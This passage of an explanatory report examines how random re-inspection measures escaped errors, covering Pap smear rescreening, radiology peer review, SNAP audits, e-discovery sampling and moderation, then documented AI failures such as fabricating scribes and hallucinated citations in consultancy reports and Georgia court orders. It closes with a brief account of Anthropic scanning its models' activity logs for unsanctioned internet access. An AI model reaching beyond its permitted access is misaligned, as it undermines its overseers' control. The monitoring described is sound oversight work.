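The 26% is also a share of executives, not an escape rate. An executive whose company let one wrong figure through counts the same as one whose company let through hundreds, and several respondents could work for the same firm. Accounting Today cites a similar survey by Schellman, an audit and compliance firm, in which 65% of respondents reported AI incidents or near-misses in the past two years. The 65% has the same weakness, and it also counts near-misses, which include errors that somebody caught.

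If the executives answered accurately, the survey shows that AI errors have got past the checks at a good number of companies. The true share could well be higher, because an executive can report only what an audit found. Executives at a company that never re-inspects its finished reports would have answered no, even if those reports contained many errors.

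## What routine random re-inspection has found

In some fields, laws or professional bodies require organisations to re-inspect finished work routinely, even when nobody suspects a problem. American laboratories have rescreened cervical smears for decades, and US states re-investigate a random sample of food-assistance cases every month. These programmes, and peer review in radiology, check decisions made mainly by people, so they are only precedents for checking AI. Lawyers inspect AI decisions directly when they sample documents that software has discarded, as do online platforms when they sample content that automated moderation has left up.

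| What is re-inspected | Who does it | Do they know the first verdict? | Whose decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative cervical smears | A second screener in the same laboratory | Yes | People's |
| Radiology reports | A colleague | Yes | People's |
| Food-assistance payments | State auditors, with federal staff repeating some reviews | Yes, they have the case file | Mainly people's |
| Documents discarded in lawsuits | Lawyers | Yes, unless someone mixes in documents that the software kept | Software's |
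| Posts left on online platforms | Trained reviewers | Varies | Largely software's |

### One smear in ten

In a cervical smear, or Pap test, a technician searches a slide of cells under a microscope for cancer or the changes that precede it. Many negative slides would otherwise be read only once, so US regulations require laboratories to rescreen at least 10% of negative cases before reporting the results. These must include both random cases and cases from women at higher risk, and the first screeners shouldn't know which slides will be chosen.

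*Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, a 1997 report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), shows how to calculate a laboratory's miss rate from rescreening results. Suppose a laboratory reads 1,000 slides and calls 20 positive, and rescreening the other 980 finds 5 more positives. The laboratory missed 5 of 25 positives, so its miss rate is 20% and its catch rate is 80%. CDC treats a miss rate above 20% as a possible sign of a problem and estimates that manual screening can't get the rate below about 5%.

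Only random rescreening can produce this rate or support a comparison between laboratories. CDC recommends focused review, such as re-reading one technician's slides, to locate a problem. CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)* shows how much the results depend on which slides are chosen. At one state laboratory, rescreeners found abnormalities in 0.7% of a random sample of negative slides and 1.5% of those from high-risk patients. The figure was 13.6% among negative slides from the five years before a woman's diagnosis with cancer or a high-grade lesion.

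The measured error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Rescreeners at another laboratory re-read 3,477 consecutive negative slides and found definite precancerous changes or worse in 0.4% of them. Including cells of uncertain significance raised the figure to 2.4%.

One independent laboratory rescreened at least a million randomly chosen slides over 15 years and found abnormalities in roughly 0.3% to 0.7% of them. *False-Negative Rate of Papanicolaou Testing*, a national survey in Thailand, covered 124 laboratories from 2010 to 2014. Its rescreeners found 0.63% of 330,075 slides (about 2,080) abnormal and another 1.82% unsatisfactory.

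Small programmes produce much less precise estimates. In *Weekly rescreening of 10% of the total cervical Papanicolaou smears*, one service rescreened 3,097 of 31,914 slides over nine months. The two readings disagreed on 29 slides. The service attributed 7 of these disagreements to errors in the first report and 2 to the rescreener's own mistakes. Even assuming the rescreeners missed nothing, scaling up the 7 errors gives about 72 in the whole workload, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 29 to 149.

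### The second reader misses errors too

Rescreeners miss many abnormal slides. According to *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (2009), most US laboratories that used rescreening reported catch rates well above 95%, while large blinded studies consistently found about 80%. The paper attributes the gap to the rescreening and cites a trial reported in *The human false-negative rate of rescreening Pap tests* (Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur, 2001), in which rescreeners caught only 30% of the abnormal slides that the first reader had missed, and none of those with more serious changes.

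If a second reader catches only 30% of the abnormal slides that the first reader missed, rescreening would overstate a laboratory's catch rate. Suppose a laboratory catches 95 abnormal slides and full rescreening turns up 5 more. Its catch rate appears to be 95%, but those 5 would represent about 17 missed slides, so the true rate is about 85%, much closer to the results of the blinded studies. The missed slides are presumably the harder ones, and a rescreener who knows that a colleague called a slide negative has little reason to expect an abnormality.

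Rescreening only the negatives also gives the laboratory no way to measure what share of abnormal slides the rescreener catches. *Surrogate indicators* describes an alternative called rapid prescreening, which a Montreal laboratory used on 51,792 slides. Before the full reading, another technician looked at each slide for 45 to 90 seconds and recorded a verdict that the full reader didn't see. If either found a slide suspicious, it went to a pathologist. The laboratory then checked how many of the abnormal slides caught by the full reader had been missed in the quick look, and used this to correct its estimate of how many the full readings missed. If quick looks catch 60% of abnormal slides and find 6 that full readings missed, the full readings probably missed about 10 in total.

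The Montreal laboratory's corrected catch rate was 85% in the first eight months and 88% in the next eight. The correction assumes that the two readers miss slides independently, so the true rates were probably somewhat lower. Individual technicians' rates ranged from 64% to 100%. Chance could explain some of that range, because the least active technician read only 281 slides, of which perhaps nine would have been abnormal.

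A 10% rescreen gives even less information about individual technicians. Suppose a technician reads 5,000 slides a year, 125 of them abnormal, and misses 25 of the abnormal ones. The rescreen would include two or three of those misses on average, and a rescreener who catches 30% of them would find fewer than one a year. If the technician missed 50, the rescreener would find an average of 1.5 a year. If the laboratory investigated any technician with three or more detected misses in a year, it would investigate the better technician in about 4% of years and the worse one in only 19%.

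The Montreal study also tested whether the share of slides a technician calls abnormal, which is similar to an overseer's override rate, could substitute for measuring the technician's catch rate. The correlation between the two was 0.83 in the first period but 0.28 in the second. The share of slides called abnormal was a useful warning only when the laboratory was making many mistakes.

### Inspectors from outside

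The federal government also sent contractors to rescreen slides in some laboratories, including some chosen at random and some that had attracted complaints. The contractors rescreened at least 0.1% of a laboratory's annual volume, with a minimum of 100 slides, and compared their findings with the reported results. The sample included slides from every technician and pathologist, and both positive and negative cases.

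A hundred slides is a small sample for such rare errors. If 0.5% of a laboratory's negatives are wrong, a random sample of 100 negatives will include none of the errors about 61% of the time. But the contractors also looked at procedures, and could rescreen more slides if the first results looked bad. CDC reports that from 1989 these surveys led to sanctions against 7.3% to 22.2% of laboratories each year, presumably of those surveyed. Regulators closed ten laboratories between 1992 and 1994.

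In 1993, one such survey found serious deficiencies at a hospital laboratory in Rhode Island. The hospital temporarily closed the laboratory and had almost 30,000 slides reviewed. The reviewers agreed with the original result in 99.4% of cases. CDC cites this as evidence that rescreening everything is rarely productive.

The 99.4% is weak evidence that the laboratory catches positive slides, because the great majority of smears are negative. In CDC's example, a laboratory that misses one positive slide in five is still right on 975 of its 980 negative results, or 99.5%. A separate estimate in CDC's appendix, apparently for the same hospital, put the miss rate below 12.5%, which is better evidence in the laboratory's favour. An early review of about 200 slides, which mixed random slides with ones from women later diagnosed with serious lesions, found precancerous changes or worse in 3.4%.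 The figure was 0.48% in a later set of 19,623 random and consecutive slides, so applying the first figure to the whole laboratory would have overestimated its errors sevenfold.

### A quick look at every slide

A laboratory can quickly review all its negative slides instead of carefully rescreening a tenth of them. Arbyn and Schenck, in *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing. A metaanalysis*, combined 14 studies of this rapid method and compared them with seven datasets on full rescreening of random samples. The table applies their averages to 100,000 negative slides.

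| | Quick look at all 100,000 | Full rescreen of a random 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra abnormal slides found | 180 | About 38 |
| Extra slides with high-grade changes | 20 | Two or three |

Full rescreening finds more abnormal slides per slide checked than the quick look, but the quick look makes up for this by covering ten times as many slides. If full rescreening were applied to all 100,000, it would find about twice as many abnormal slides as the quick look, but only about a quarter more of those with high-grade changes. Only about 9% of the slides that looked suspicious turned out to be abnormal, so finding each abnormal slide required a closer reading of about 11 slides.

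The quick look was much worse at measuring performance. It gave a miss rate of 2.0% for the first reading, whereas blinded studies suggest about 20%. A laboratory that wants to catch more errors should prefer the quick look, but it needs a better estimate of its miss rate from another source.

When the Welsh screening programme began in 1999, every laboratory in Wales was already using some version of a quick second look at slides, according to *Technological advances*, a review of the programme. The programme later standardised the method and recommended 60 seconds per slide. At least two laboratories had been planting known positive slides to test whether their second readers found them.

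Machines can also choose the slides for a full rescreen. Patten, Lee and colleagues (1997), in *The AutoPap 300 QC System multicenter clinical trials*, tested a device that scored negative slides and selected the most suspicious 10%. Among 14,914 cases at six centres, the selected slides contained 35% of all the missed abnormalities and 52% of those with definite precancerous changes or worse. A random 10% would have contained about 10% of each. Patten worked for the manufacturer, and the study counted only abnormalities that technicians found on rescreening, but an advantage of three to five times is still large. About half of the more serious misses were among the slides the device didn't select, and a laboratory would need to sample those slides at random to know that.

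### Colleagues who grade one another

RADPEER is a peer-review programme run by the American College of Radiology. A radiologist reading a new scan usually compares it with the patient's earlier scans, and can grade the earlier report at the same time. *Prevalence, features, and explanations of missed and misinterpreted pancreatic cancer on imaging* describes the 2016 version of the grading scale, in which 1 means agreement, 2 means an understandable miss, and 3 means a finding that the first reader should have made.

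RADPEER is cheap because radiologists grade earlier readings during normal work, but a department that relies on this doesn't get a random sample. Patients who come back for another scan are likely to be sicker than those who don't, and some abnormalities are easier to see on the old scan once the radiologist has seen them on the new one. Both effects should raise the number of discrepancies, yet critics complain that RADPEER finds too few.

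Blinded studies have found that radiologists disagree in 30% of cases or more, far above the rates found in peer review. Some researchers attribute the gap to radiologists' reluctance to criticise colleagues, but *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* points out that differences in the cases could explain part of it. Most disagreements concern something the first reader missed, and a normal scan contains nothing to miss. If radiologists overlook a fifth of abnormalities, they will miss something in 12% of cases in a study where 60% of scans are abnormal, but in only 3% in a clinic where 15% are. Research protocols also require readers to record a wider range of findings than an ordinary report does.

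Reviewers are freer to disagree when correcting the report is part of their job. In *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies*, consultants' final reports differed from trainees' provisional ones in 14% of 1,250 CT scans, and 6% of scans had major discrepancies. The trainees' inexperience must explain some of the difference from peer review, so the study doesn't show how often consultants would report discrepancies in each other's work if they felt equally free to do so.

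A department could measure reviewers' reluctance to mark colleagues' reports as wrong by inserting reports with known errors into peer review and counting how many its radiologists flag. Without such a test, a low discrepancy rate could mean that the radiologists are good, that most patients are healthy, or that reviewers are not reporting errors they notice.

### Food assistance and the incentive to find fewer errors

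The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income Americans buy food. States decide who qualifies and how much they receive, and the federal government has historically paid the full cost of the benefits. Each month, every state draws a random sample of households receiving benefits. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how state auditors then review each case file, interview the household again and collect new evidence about its circumstances. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, states conduct about 50,000 of these reviews a year, and federal staff repeat about 25,000 of them. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) combines the two sets of results to estimate each state's error rate.

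This check is far more thorough than a second look at a slide, because auditors can find income that the household never reported and the case file doesn't mention. Auditors know what the state originally decided, but they shouldn't know the people involved, so the Code of Federal Regulations' *Performance Reporting System* generally bars local office staff from doing the reviews.

The result is a rate in dollars:

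payment error rate = (overpayments + underpayments) / total benefits

The SNAP payment error rate adds overpayments and underpayments together. If a state pays $2,000 in benefits, with one household getting $100 too much and another $100 too little, the rate is 10%, even though the total is right. Small errors don't count, and the threshold was $56 in the 2024 fiscal year. The national rate was 10.93% that year, according to USDA (2025), and 10.62% the next, which USDA (2026) puts at $10.1 billion. APHSA's *What to Know About the SNAP PER* lists denied applications among the things the rate doesn't measure, so a state that wrongly turned away eligible families could still have a low rate.

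A decade earlier, the programme reported a much lower national error rate, 3.66% in 2014, partly because states had hired consultants and set up committees to look for ways to reduce the errors auditors had found, instead of improving the original decisions. Harden, an official in the department's inspector general's office, told the Senate that nobody could have confidence in the reported rate.

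Agri-Pulse's *States fiddle with SNAP error rates to win bonuses from USDA* reports that eight states claimed SNAP error rates of 1.16% or lower in 2014, and that seven of them had hired the same consulting firm. A later federal review found problems in all eight states and determined that Alaska had destroyed records. In 2017, three state agencies settled federal claims that they had falsified their data and unlawfully obtained bonuses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Errors and Fraud in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)*.

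The states doing the first review stood to gain from finding fewer errors, and the federal re-review didn't correct for the resulting bias. The sampling was random throughout, and a larger sample would only have reproduced the same bias more precisely. Part of the rise from 3.66% to nearly 11% may reflect more honest counting, so it can't be read as a tripling of real errors.

A 2025 law raised the financial stakes. States with an error rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of benefit costs, in most cases as early as October 2027. They must also submit a plan for correcting the causes of their errors. States therefore have equally strong reasons to improve their decisions and to understate errors in the reviews. An AI company would face the same problem if it based staff bonuses on an escape rate that its own staff measured.

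### A simulation of AI-assisted review

Reviewing 50,000 cases does almost nothing to correct the rest of the caseload. To lower their error rates, some states assign experienced staff to double-check selected cases before any money goes out, and many use statistical models to choose the cases. The random reviews make this targeting possible by showing which kinds of household and which parts of a case have produced errors.

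In November 2026, Chohlas-Wood used a simulation to test whether AI would help staff double-check cases, comparing three ways to direct their work. The simulation started from real audit records for 2024, but no AI system read any case files. In the first method, a risk model trained on the 2022 and 2023 audits ranked the cases, and staff searched the riskiest for errors. In the second, a hypothetical language model flagged specific discrepancies for staff to check, such as a wage that didn't match the pay stub. In the third, staff checked the flags in order of risk, then searched cases without flags.

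| | Risk model | AI flags | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| States brought below 6%, of 27 above it | 25 | 19 | 26 |

The 27 include the District of Columbia, which no method brought below the threshold. In the 25 states where both the risk model alone and the combined method succeeded, the risk model alone typically took about seven times as much staff time.

Much of that advantage follows from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that a flag takes 5 minutes to check, that 80% of flags are right, and that staff correct 80% of the real errors they check. At those rates, a reviewer corrects 7.7 errors an hour. Searching one part of a case without a flag takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time. A reviewer would make only three successful searches an hour even if every part contained an error, and most parts contain none. The combined method remained cheaper in most states when Chohlas-Wood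 varied these numbers one at a time, but nobody yet knows whether a real system would come close to them.

The imagined system also can't flag errors that leave no trace in the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. Because of this, AI flags alone couldn't bring the rate below 6% in Massachusetts. In California they could, with about a tenth of the staff time that the risk model needed. When Chohlas-Wood changed which kinds of error the AI could detect, the number of states that flags alone brought below the threshold ranged from 14 to 27.

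If a state tried such a system, the monthly random reviews would show whether payment errors fell, including errors the AI could not flag. The state would need to keep its auditors from seeing the AI's flags, because otherwise they could miss the same errors the AI missed.

### Documents that software has discarded

In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents for the ones relevant to the case. Software often does most of the sorting, and lawyers never read the bulk of what it discards. In an elusion test, they read a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate the elusion rate, which is the share of all discarded documents that are relevant.

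A search can miss a large share of the relevant documents and still have a low elusion rate. Suppose the software sorts a million documents in each of two lawsuits, and lawyers find 15 relevant documents in a random sample of 1,500 from each discarded pile. The elusion rate is 1% in both cases.

| | Lawsuit A | Lawsuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found by the software | 80,000 | 8,000 |
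| Documents discarded | 900,000 | 990,000 |
| Relevant documents discarded, at 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Share of relevant documents found | 90% | 45% |

The last row shows the software's catch rate for relevant documents, which Williams and others call recall. In lawsuit B, sampling error alone means the rate could be anywhere from about 33% to 59%.

Lawyers also disagree about what is relevant, and with so few relevant documents found, each disagreement matters. If a second lawyer judged 7 of the 15 documents in lawsuit B irrelevant, the estimated recall would rise from 45% to 60% with no change in the software's output. The first lawyer may also have missed relevant documents, so the second needs to read some of those the first judged irrelevant. Neither lawyer should know whether the software kept or discarded a document, which is easy to arrange by mixing in documents that it kept.

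The same method works for any AI system that sorts items into two categories, such as the model that labelled LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. A clinic could use it to check patient messages that an AI system has marked as not urgent.

### Posts that automated moderation has left up

Online platforms remove large amounts of content automatically and sample what remains to estimate how much breaks their rules. Meta has published an estimate of the share of views that go to violating content, which it calls prevalence, and YouTube has published a similar "violative view rate". For both, reviewers label a random sample of views. Meta's term is confusing here because its figure measures what people see after moderation, so it is closer to an escape rate.

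Sampling views gives more weight to posts that many people see. If 100 of 10,000 posts break the rules but get only 1,000 of a million views, the violation rate is 1% in a sample of posts and 0.1% in a sample of views. The view-based rate better measures how often users encounter violations, but it is a poor measure of rare and severe ones, such as a threat that only its target reads.

Neither figure is the software's catch rate, meaning the share of all violations that it finds. Platforms often publish the share of removed content that their systems found before any user reported it, which is easy to mistake for the catch rate. Suppose software finds 990 violating posts, users report another 10, and 2,000 stay up unnoticed. The platform could truthfully report that its software found 99% of the removed posts, but the software caught only 33% of the violations. Only a random sample of the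 posts still online can be used to estimate how many violations were missed.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. A platform could calculate an error rate solely by counting how many automated removals it later reversed. That rate would leave out wrongful removals that it never reversed and all the violations that its software missed.

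## Audits and failures of deployed AI services

Most of what the public knows about errors in deployed AI services comes from buyers who tested products before approving them, lawyers who checked their opponents' citations, and outsiders who looked up the references in published reports. Laboratories and benefit agencies, by contrast, re-inspect random samples of their own work. The way people find defects affects what we can infer about the ones they missed.

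### Twenty approved note-takers in Ontario

Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, keeps a list of approved AI scribes that doctors and other health workers can buy. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) examined how the agency chose them.

During the selection, the agency gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran the recordings through their systems and sent back the notes. Medical professionals assessed whether each note was accurate and complete. The auditors later read the medical professionals' comments on the 20 vendors that won approval.

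| Error in the notes | Approved products, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Fabricated content | 9 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Missed key mental-health details in at least one of the two notes | 17 |
| Missed them in both notes | 6 |

The fabrications included blood tests and referrals to therapy that nobody in the recordings had mentioned. One note included the phrase "no masses found", though nobody in the recording had discussed masses.

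The evaluators had noticed these errors before Supply Ontario approved the products. The accuracy of the notes counted for only 20 of the 530 points, compared with 159 for having a presence in Ontario. Vendors needed 371 points overall but had no minimum for accuracy, so a product could have scored zero for accuracy and still been approved. The approved products averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

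The test used known inputs, and it can't show how often notes from real appointments contain errors. The share of products that fail also depends on how many recordings each one gets. If every note had the same 26% chance of containing a fabrication, about 45% of products would fabricate something in at least one of two notes, which is what the evaluators found. With ten recordings each, 95% would. Two clean notes are also weak evidence that a product is reliable, because one that fabricates something in 78% of its notes would still produce two clean notes 5% of the time.

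Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for government procurement, told reporters that the errors arose while officials were reviewing the products. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* quotes him as saying, "that's not actually in operational use with doctors". He is right that the audit didn't show an error reaching a patient's record. But Supply Ontario went on to approve these products, and doctors who bought one could expect similar drafts unless the vendor had since improved it. The test may even have made the products look better than they were. Vendors produced the notes out of the evaluators' sight. They signed a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but the auditors point out that a vendor could have run a recording through its product several times.

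OntarioMD, a subsidiary of Ontario's medical association, had told doctors to review every AI-generated note, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended that Supply Ontario make vendors add this requirement. The agency agreed but promised only to explore with vendors whether future purchases could include it.

A confirmation button might prompt some doctors to read more carefully, and it would record when they signed off, but another sign-off is weak evidence that anyone found the errors. None of the audit's five recommendations on AI scribes included inspecting a sample of notes from real appointments, before or after the doctor's review.

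### What fifty notes can rule out

Researchers have audited AI-drafted notes more closely, usually in small samples. The emergency-department study described earlier found one invented procedure and six omissions in 50 drafts, and five of six physicians removed the invented procedure. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, tested two commercial scribes on 11 scripts based on real outpatient visits. Medical residents played the physician and researchers played the patient. Two residents read each script to each product. The residents then checked the resulting 44 notes and found 127 errors, 88 of them omissions, in 31 of the notes.

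| Finding | Count | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency drafts with an invention | 1 of 50 | 0.05% to 11% |
| Emergency drafts with an omission | 6 of 50 | 5% to 24% |
| Physicians who removed the invention | 5 of 6 | 36% to 99.6% |
| Scribe notes with at least one error | 31 of 44 | 55% to 83% |

These intervals assume simple random samples, but none of the counts came from one. The 44 scribe notes came from only 11 scripts, and if notes from the same script had a correlation of 0.5, the last interval would widen to about 44% to 88%. The study still shows that errors of the kind the residents counted were not rare in these products on these scripts. It provides much less evidence about any particular serious error. If none of the 44 notes had contained a wrong dose, the true rate of notes with wrong doses could still be as high as about 7%.

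The emergency-department result is even less precise in practical terms. The hospital, in Seoul, receives about 60,000 emergency visits a year, and its emergency physicians discharge about 70% of those patients, which means about 42,000 discharge notes. If between 0.05% and 11% of drafts contain an invention, the number of such drafts each year could be anywhere from about 20 to about 4,500. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 drafts with no inventions.

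The catch rate of five in six is also probably higher than it would be in ordinary work. The physicians in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* wrote up 50 cases by hand, took a one-hour break, and then edited AI drafts for the same cases. They had already read the record of the patient who received no splint, but one of the six still left the splint in the AI draft.

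The reviewers' edits also appear to have harmed some notes. Three other physicians, who did not know how each note had been written, rated the unedited drafts 4.45 for correctness on a five-point scale and the edited versions 4.38. Completeness fell by a similar amount, though the edited notes were more concise. The difference is small and the raters agreed poorly on correctness, but it suggests that the reviewers sometimes removed or changed good content. A measure of escaped errors alone would miss any damage that reviewers do to sound drafts.

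Larger samples narrow the intervals, but the error rate still depends on what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues found at least one confirmed error in 31.3% of 565 notes, with an interval of 27.0% to 35.6%. Biro and colleagues found 70%, and sampling error can't explain the gap. The products, the consultations or the standards for counting errors may have differed. When Fox and colleagues varied the standard on a sample of their own notes, the share with a confirmed error ranged from 28% to 97%.

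Evidence from live work is scarcer. Fox and colleagues cite a pilot in which physicians assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes from real appointments and reported accidental omissions in 18%. The physicians could report only the omissions they noticed, so the true figure was probably higher.

Few of these audits show whether AI drafts are worse than what doctors write unaided. Fox and colleagues also cite a comparison by a scribe vendor, which found hallucinations in 31% of AI-drafted notes and 20% of physicians' own notes for the same visits. Either physicians often write down things that didn't happen or the raters applied a very strict standard. Either way, the 31% would look much worse without the 20% for comparison.

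### Consultancy reports with invented references

Outsiders can seldom check medical notes, which are private, but anyone can look up the references in a published report. Several large consulting firms have had to correct or withdraw reports after outsiders did so.

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report by Deloitte on a system for enforcing the rules on welfare payments. The report cited academic papers that don't exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, told the media that the report was "full of fabricated references", according to Fortune (2025). The department published a revised version online in early October, and Deloitte agreed to refund part of the $290,000 fee.

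The Australian government said Deloitte had "confirmed some footnotes and references were incorrect", according to a statement quoted in Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI*. The revised report disclosed the use of a generative AI model. The government added that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

A month later, the Independent, a news outlet, found the same kind of error in a Deloitte report on health staffing for a Canadian province. Some citations credited invented papers to real researchers who said they had never worked together. Deloitte Canada told Fortune (2025) that it stood behind its recommendations and was correcting a small number of citations. But the report had used invented papers to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness. Either those conclusions needed other evidence once the papers were removed,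 or they had never depended on the papers and the citations misled readers about the evidence behind them.

Rudge and the Independent each found problems in a single report. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and invented references, has searched more systematically. Its *Chasing the Hallucinations* describes an automated search of public reports by major consulting firms, with a staff member checking the results by hand. In May 2026, GPTZero published its findings on a 44-page report by EY's Canadian arm about fraud in loyalty schemes. The report named two partners and a senior manager as its authors. GPTZero judged 16 of its 27 references to be hallucinated, and EY took the report down, according to Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations* (2026).

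The count of 16 may be slightly too high. GPTZero says the web page for one reference "has been removed or never existed", and a dead link is consistent with either. Other cases are much clearer. The EY report cited a McKinsey study that doesn't exist, and GPTZero found the same false citation in a blog post from six months earlier. A reviewer who searched for the study's title might have found what looked like independent confirmation. An Australian article that cited the EY report ran in more than 60 newspapers, which spread the error further.

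Abdul Ghani, an accounting manager who discusses these cases in a magazine for accountants, thinks the firms almost certainly reviewed the reports before publishing them. He argues that reviewers ordinarily look for human errors, such as misjudgements and wrong calculations, and therefore miss invented sources. That may explain the false references, but the EY report also contained a more familiar error, a contradiction that a careful reader could have noticed without looking anything up. Its summary put the whole market for loyalty points at $200 billion, with 30% to 50% of points going unused, while page 10 gave $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone.

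It may also be that nobody reviewed the references at all. Accounting Today cites a McKinsey survey in which only 27% of respondents at organisations using generative AI said that employees check all AI-generated content before use. Confirming that a source exists is one of the easiest checks in this field. At two minutes per reference, checking EY's 27 references this way would have taken less than an hour. Checking whether a real source supports the claim takes longer, because someone has to read it.

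### Invented cases that judges signed

Invented cases have appeared in judges' own orders, even though errors in court filings should be easier to catch, since a judge reads the filings and the other side has every reason to attack them. One reason is that judges in many US state courts commonly rely on lawyers to draft their orders, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, explains. The judge is then responsible for checking a draft written by one of the parties.

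In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Court of Appeals of Georgia, 2025), a woman had asked a trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband hadn't tried hard enough to find her before the case went ahead. His lawyer's response cited seven cases, none of which appear to exist. Two of them ended up in the judge's order refusing her request, an order the husband's lawyer had apparently prepared. When the wife pointed this out on appeal, the lawyer's reply brief ignored the point, and 11 of its 15 citations were to fictitious or irrelevant cases. The appeal court cancelled the order and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most it could impose, but made no finding about how the false cases got into the order.

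Georgia's highest court dealt with a more serious example in *Payne v. State* (2026). Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence for murder, had asked for a new trial. The prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, used AI to draft the briefs opposing the request and a proposed order denying it, and didn't verify the citations. In September 2025, the trial judge issued an order that was largely Leslie's work.

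The justices raised the problem themselves when they heard the appeal the following March. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Chief justice presses Clayton prosecutor about citing cases that don’t exist* (2026), the chief justice told Leslie that at least five of the cited cases didn't exist and at least five more citations didn't support the points they were cited for. Leslie replied that she didn't believe the citations had been in the version she prepared. She later acknowledged using AI for the briefs and the proposed order.

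In its first written list, the Supreme Court of Georgia identified nine bad citations in the trial judge's order. Leslie then identified 12 more in her briefs to the trial court, and the justices found at least one more. Two of these later finds were also in the order, bringing its total to at least 11. The court cancelled the order and told the trial judge to issue a new one that neither side's lawyers had prepared. It also barred Leslie from practising before it for six months.

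A third Georgia order came before the Court of Appeals in June 2026, in *Henry County Schools v. Grant*. A lawyer for the plaintiffs had drafted the order, which relied on at least one invented case, misquoted real ones and ignored binding Georgia precedent. The appeals court called it "regrettable that the trial court failed to identify any of these errors" (quoted in Berman, 2026, *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*).

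The missing precedent is the kind of omission that Williams says a reader can find only by redoing the legal research. Appeal courts do much of that research anyway, and opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to do it, which probably helps explain why so many of the known failures come from courts. Uncontested cases have neither safeguard. In the Los Angeles default judgments, for example, the defendant never responds, so court staff may be the only people who check the plaintiff's papers.

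### How the known defects came to light

| Case | Defect | Checks it passed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario scribes | Fabrications, wrong drugs, missing mental-health details | Procurement, although the evaluators had noticed the errors | Product test with known recordings; auditors then read the evaluators' comments |
| Seoul emergency notes | Invented splint and dressing | One of six physicians | Researchers' audit of 50 drafts |
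| Deloitte Australia | Invented papers and court quotation | The firm and the government department | Outside academic |
| Deloitte Canada | Invented papers | The firm and the provincial government | News outlet |
| EY Canada | 16 of 27 references judged invented | The firm | Outside company's automated search, with a check by hand |
| *Shahid v. Esaam* | Two invented cases in a court order | Husband's lawyer and trial judge | Opposing party, on appeal |
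| *Payne v. State* | At least 11 bad citations in a court order | Prosecutor and trial judge | Appeal judges |
| *Henry County Schools v. Grant* | Invented case, misquotations, missing precedent | Plaintiffs' lawyer and trial judge | Appeal |

None of these defects came to light through a random check of delivered work. Random checks may still find defects that never become public, because an organisation has little reason to announce defects in its own work. Many of the executives in Workiva's survey said that internal audits had found AI errors that had already reached the board or outsiders, and few such audits become public. Outsiders are even less likely to learn of errors caught before delivery.

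The cases also give a distorted picture of which defects are common. Nearly all the examples from consultancies and courts involve invented sources, which an outsider can expose with a search engine. An outsider can't easily tell what a consultancy report left out, yet omissions made up 69% of the errors that Biro and colleagues counted in medical notes. An organisation that used news stories to decide what to check would probably put too much effort into finding false references and too little into finding missing facts.

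Nor can a growing list of failures show that errors are becoming more common. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, maintains a database of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, as Vaquill AI reports. A filing with an invented case gets into the database only if someone notices the problem and a court writes about it:

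cases listed = filings × share with invented material × share noticed × share that a court writes about

The threefold rise could come from any of these factors, or from better coverage by the database. If courts and opponents had noticed 5% of bad filings in 2025 and 15% in 2026, the list would have tripled with no increase in bad filings. Detection has probably improved, since judges now know about the problem, several companies sell tools for finding it, and Charlotin offers an automated reference checker. AI use in legal work has presumably grown too, and the database doesn't show how much of the rise comes from each.

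A failure rate requires a count of everything examined, including the items with nothing wrong. GPTZero publishes its findings on consultancy reports one at a time, so readers can't tell whether EY's was one bad report among ten or among a thousand. A rate can be estimated for academic conferences because the set of accepted papers is known. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper on the workload of people who review AI output, cites an estimate that about one in twenty peer-reviewed papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, leading conferences on machine learning and computer security, had at least two references that were probably invented. The estimate is uncertain because a detection tool can mistake a badly formatted reference for an invented one.

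A court could produce a similar figure for its own filings. If 1% of filings cited an invented case, a random sample of 300 would include at least one such filing 95% of the time. Checking the sample would take about 75 hours, at 15 citations per filing and a minute per citation. Misrepresented real cases would take much longer to find and may be more common. For one British immigration case, Charlotin lists one fabricated authority and four misrepresented ones.

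## When the checker is an AI model

People who inspect finished work can usually read only a sample, but an AI model can read all of it. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a search of about 481 million records of its models' activity for signs of internet access. A first scan picked out 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. At a minute per record, that review would have taken one person about 85 years of full-time work.

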